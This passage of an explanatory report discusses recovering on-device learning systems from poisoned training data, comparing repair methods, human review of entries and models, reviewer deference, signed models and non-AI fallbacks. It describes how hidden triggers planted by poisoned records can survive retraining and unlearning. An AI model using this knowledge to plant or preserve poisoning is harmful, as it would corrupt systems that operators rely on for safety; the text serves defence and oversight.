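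The simplest method is to continue training on the clean data. After an attack meant to do general damage, this raised the image classifier's accuracy from 81.7% to 87.7%, close to the 89.2% reached by retraining. But it usually failed against targeted attacks, even when overall accuracy was high. De Santana and Cordeiro measured only overall accuracy, so their results do not show that the same repairs would work against an attacker.

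Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failures, based on tests with simpler models. Poisoned records moved the weights further than ordinary records did, and in directions that training on clean data barely affects. Suppose a model has two weights, and the loss on clean data depends only on the first. If poison has moved the second weight from 0 to 3, training further to reduce that loss will leave it at 3.

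Even full retraining fails if some poisoned data remains undiscovered. In experiments from *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, an attacker manipulated 1% of the training data, and retraining after removing 80% of the manipulated records did not undo the damage. *Potion* (2024) explains that the remaining records can put a hidden trigger back into the new model. In the warehouse, finding four of the five false day reports would leave nights looking 2.7 times as dangerous as days, instead of four times.

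One method for removing the influence of bad records weakens the model weights that matter much more to the known bad records than to the rest of the data. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, this method removed one type of hidden trigger when only 10% of the manipulated records were known. However, Pawelczyk and colleagues found it and seven other methods unreliable. *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (2025) introduces a newer method designed to handle different kinds of bad data and incomplete lists of bad records.

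After any repair, someone should repeat the case that exposed the fault. *MUBox* (2025) reports two shortcuts to full retraining that kept a classifier useful, but the classifier still gave nearly all the poisoned images the attacker's false labels. For the warehouse, retraining from a clean version is probably less work than checking whether a shortcut worked.

### Where people can check the system

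A person can review every entry before training. In the cheese factory design, someone has to label each new sample before the model can train on it. García-Santaclara and colleagues tested the system on a Raspberry Pi in a simulation that used real factory data. Of 50 production runs, 24 were defective, and the model raised an alarm for 17 of those. The factory's laboratory tests the finished cheese, so a reviewer there can check a label against a measurement, while a reviewer of near misses may have only a short description of what happened.

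Reviewing only doubtful entries saves time, but the device has to recognise which ones are doubtful. The factory inspection results show how badly this can go. If a person had reviewed all the images that the filters rejected, the workload and the errors found would have been:

| Product and filter | Images to review | Wrong labels among them |
|---|---|---|
| Sticks, confidence filter | 18% | 30% of all wrong labels |
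| Sticks, both filters | 41% | 63% |
| Bottles, confidence filter | 4% | 7% |
| Bottles, both filters | 63% | 83% |

The confidence filter alone would have hidden most of the mistakes from the reviewer, because the model was confident about them. With the drift filter added, the system caught many more, but a person had to review a large share of the images. Checking a small random sample of the accepted entries would at least give an estimate of how many mistakes the filters let through.

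A person can also review each candidate model. Sen and colleagues let an engineer decide when to retrain, how much old data to replay and which version to use. The Navy supervisor approves new weights. The reviewer can notice that a model has become worse at detecting incidents, but test scores will not reveal a hidden trigger or a false entry that also affected the test set. Model review therefore works best alongside some review of entries.

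### What review costs

Suppose a company has 200 devices, each with 20 entries a month. Reviewing all 4,000 entries at three minutes each takes 200 hours a month, which is more than one full-time job. The other options depend on how many entries look doubtful and how long it takes to assess a model. With 10% doubtful entries and half an hour per model, both invented figures, the costs are:

| What a person reviews each month | Number | Time |
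|---|---|---|
| Every entry | 4,000 | 200 hours |
| Doubtful entries only | 400 | 20 hours |
| A separate candidate model for each device | 200 | 100 hours |
| One candidate model shared by all devices | 1 | 30 minutes |

These devices are much busier than the one in the warehouse, where reviewing a year's 15 entries would take 45 minutes. None of these options finds unreported incidents. A reviewer would have to check about 100 quiet shifts to find one, which would take five hours at the same three minutes each.

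In three minutes, a reviewer may be able to compare a report with sensor readings, but probably not watch camera footage or call the person who filed it. If each entry took ten minutes, the company would need 667 hours of review a month. It could start with the entries that would change the model most and still sample the others at random.

### Mistakes by reviewers and deference to the model

Reviewers also make mistakes. Paid online workers gave wrong labels to 40% of the images in one version of CIFAR-100, and hospital staff had not recognised the harm in 46% of the cases that their hospitals failed to record. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often a trained safety officer would mislabel near misses, but both show why an operator should not assume human labels are correct.

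If a warehouse reviewer made the wrong decision on 20% of entries, they would on average keep eight of the 10 true reports and one of the five false ones. The share of false reports would fall from 33% to 11%, but the training data would lack two reported incidents as well as the 10 that nobody reported. Marking an entry as uncertain and keeping it out of training until someone investigates would be safer than deleting it.

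A reviewer who defers to the device can be least useful where the device is wrong. Suppose the screen shows the device's opinion, and the device wrongly accepts four of the five false reports. If the reviewer simply agrees with the device half of the time and otherwise judges as before, an average of 2.5 false reports would get through instead of one.

There is little direct evidence on how often this happens when people review training data. The Toronto clinicians disagreed with 34 of 100 alerts, so experienced staff do not always defer to a model. But they were judging patients they knew, and disagreement does not show who was right. Goodman and colleagues did not test how well supervisors judge new weights, and García-Santaclara and colleagues give no error rate for the people who label samples.

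An operator can measure both problems by mixing in entries with known correct labels and showing reviewers the device's output for only half of them. With 50 test entries in each half, the test would take five hours, and a rise in the error rate from 20% to 50% would be hard to miss. Asking reviewers to decide before they see the device's output is an easy precaution in any case.

### Signed models, logs and a fallback without AI

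The July 2026 guidance from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends protections that could support rollback and review. It advises organisations to digitally sign models and settings, and to have each device check the signature before loading them. Devices should also send a monitoring system records of the model's digital fingerprint, its outputs and the condition of the sensors. If the connection is lost, they should store the records and send them later. The guidance also recommends tamper-resistant logs of both the AI's actions and people's interventions, so that investigators can review incidents and near misses.

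The guidance contains no advice on training on the device, so its recommendation on signatures is hard to apply. Every retraining changes the weights, so the old signature no longer matches. The device could sign its own updates, but an attacker who controlled the device could then sign a poisoned model. It could instead send each retrained model to a central server for approval, but a device on a ship or in a mine might wait weeks for a connection.

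A valid signature also shows only that nobody has changed the model since it was signed, not that the incident reports were true. The Centre advises smaller organisations to set alerts for changed fingerprints, but a device that retrains every week would set off an alert every week, and the operator would have to match each change to an approved update in the log. The guidance does not cover how to check entries before local training, which tests a new model should pass, or how many old versions and buffers to keep.

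The Centre's advice on fallbacks applies however a device learns. Where AI controls physical equipment, the Centre recommends safety controls that do not depend on the AI, such as emergency stops and valves that close by themselves. People should be able to override the AI without relying on it to respond, and organisations should test these controls regularly.

In the warehouse, each forklift could have a mechanical speed limiter, and the site could set a fixed speed limit for wet floors. The learning device could lower the speed but never raise it above those limits. If the supervisor finds a false entry and no saved version seems trustworthy, the site can switch the device off and keep working within those limits while someone checks the log.
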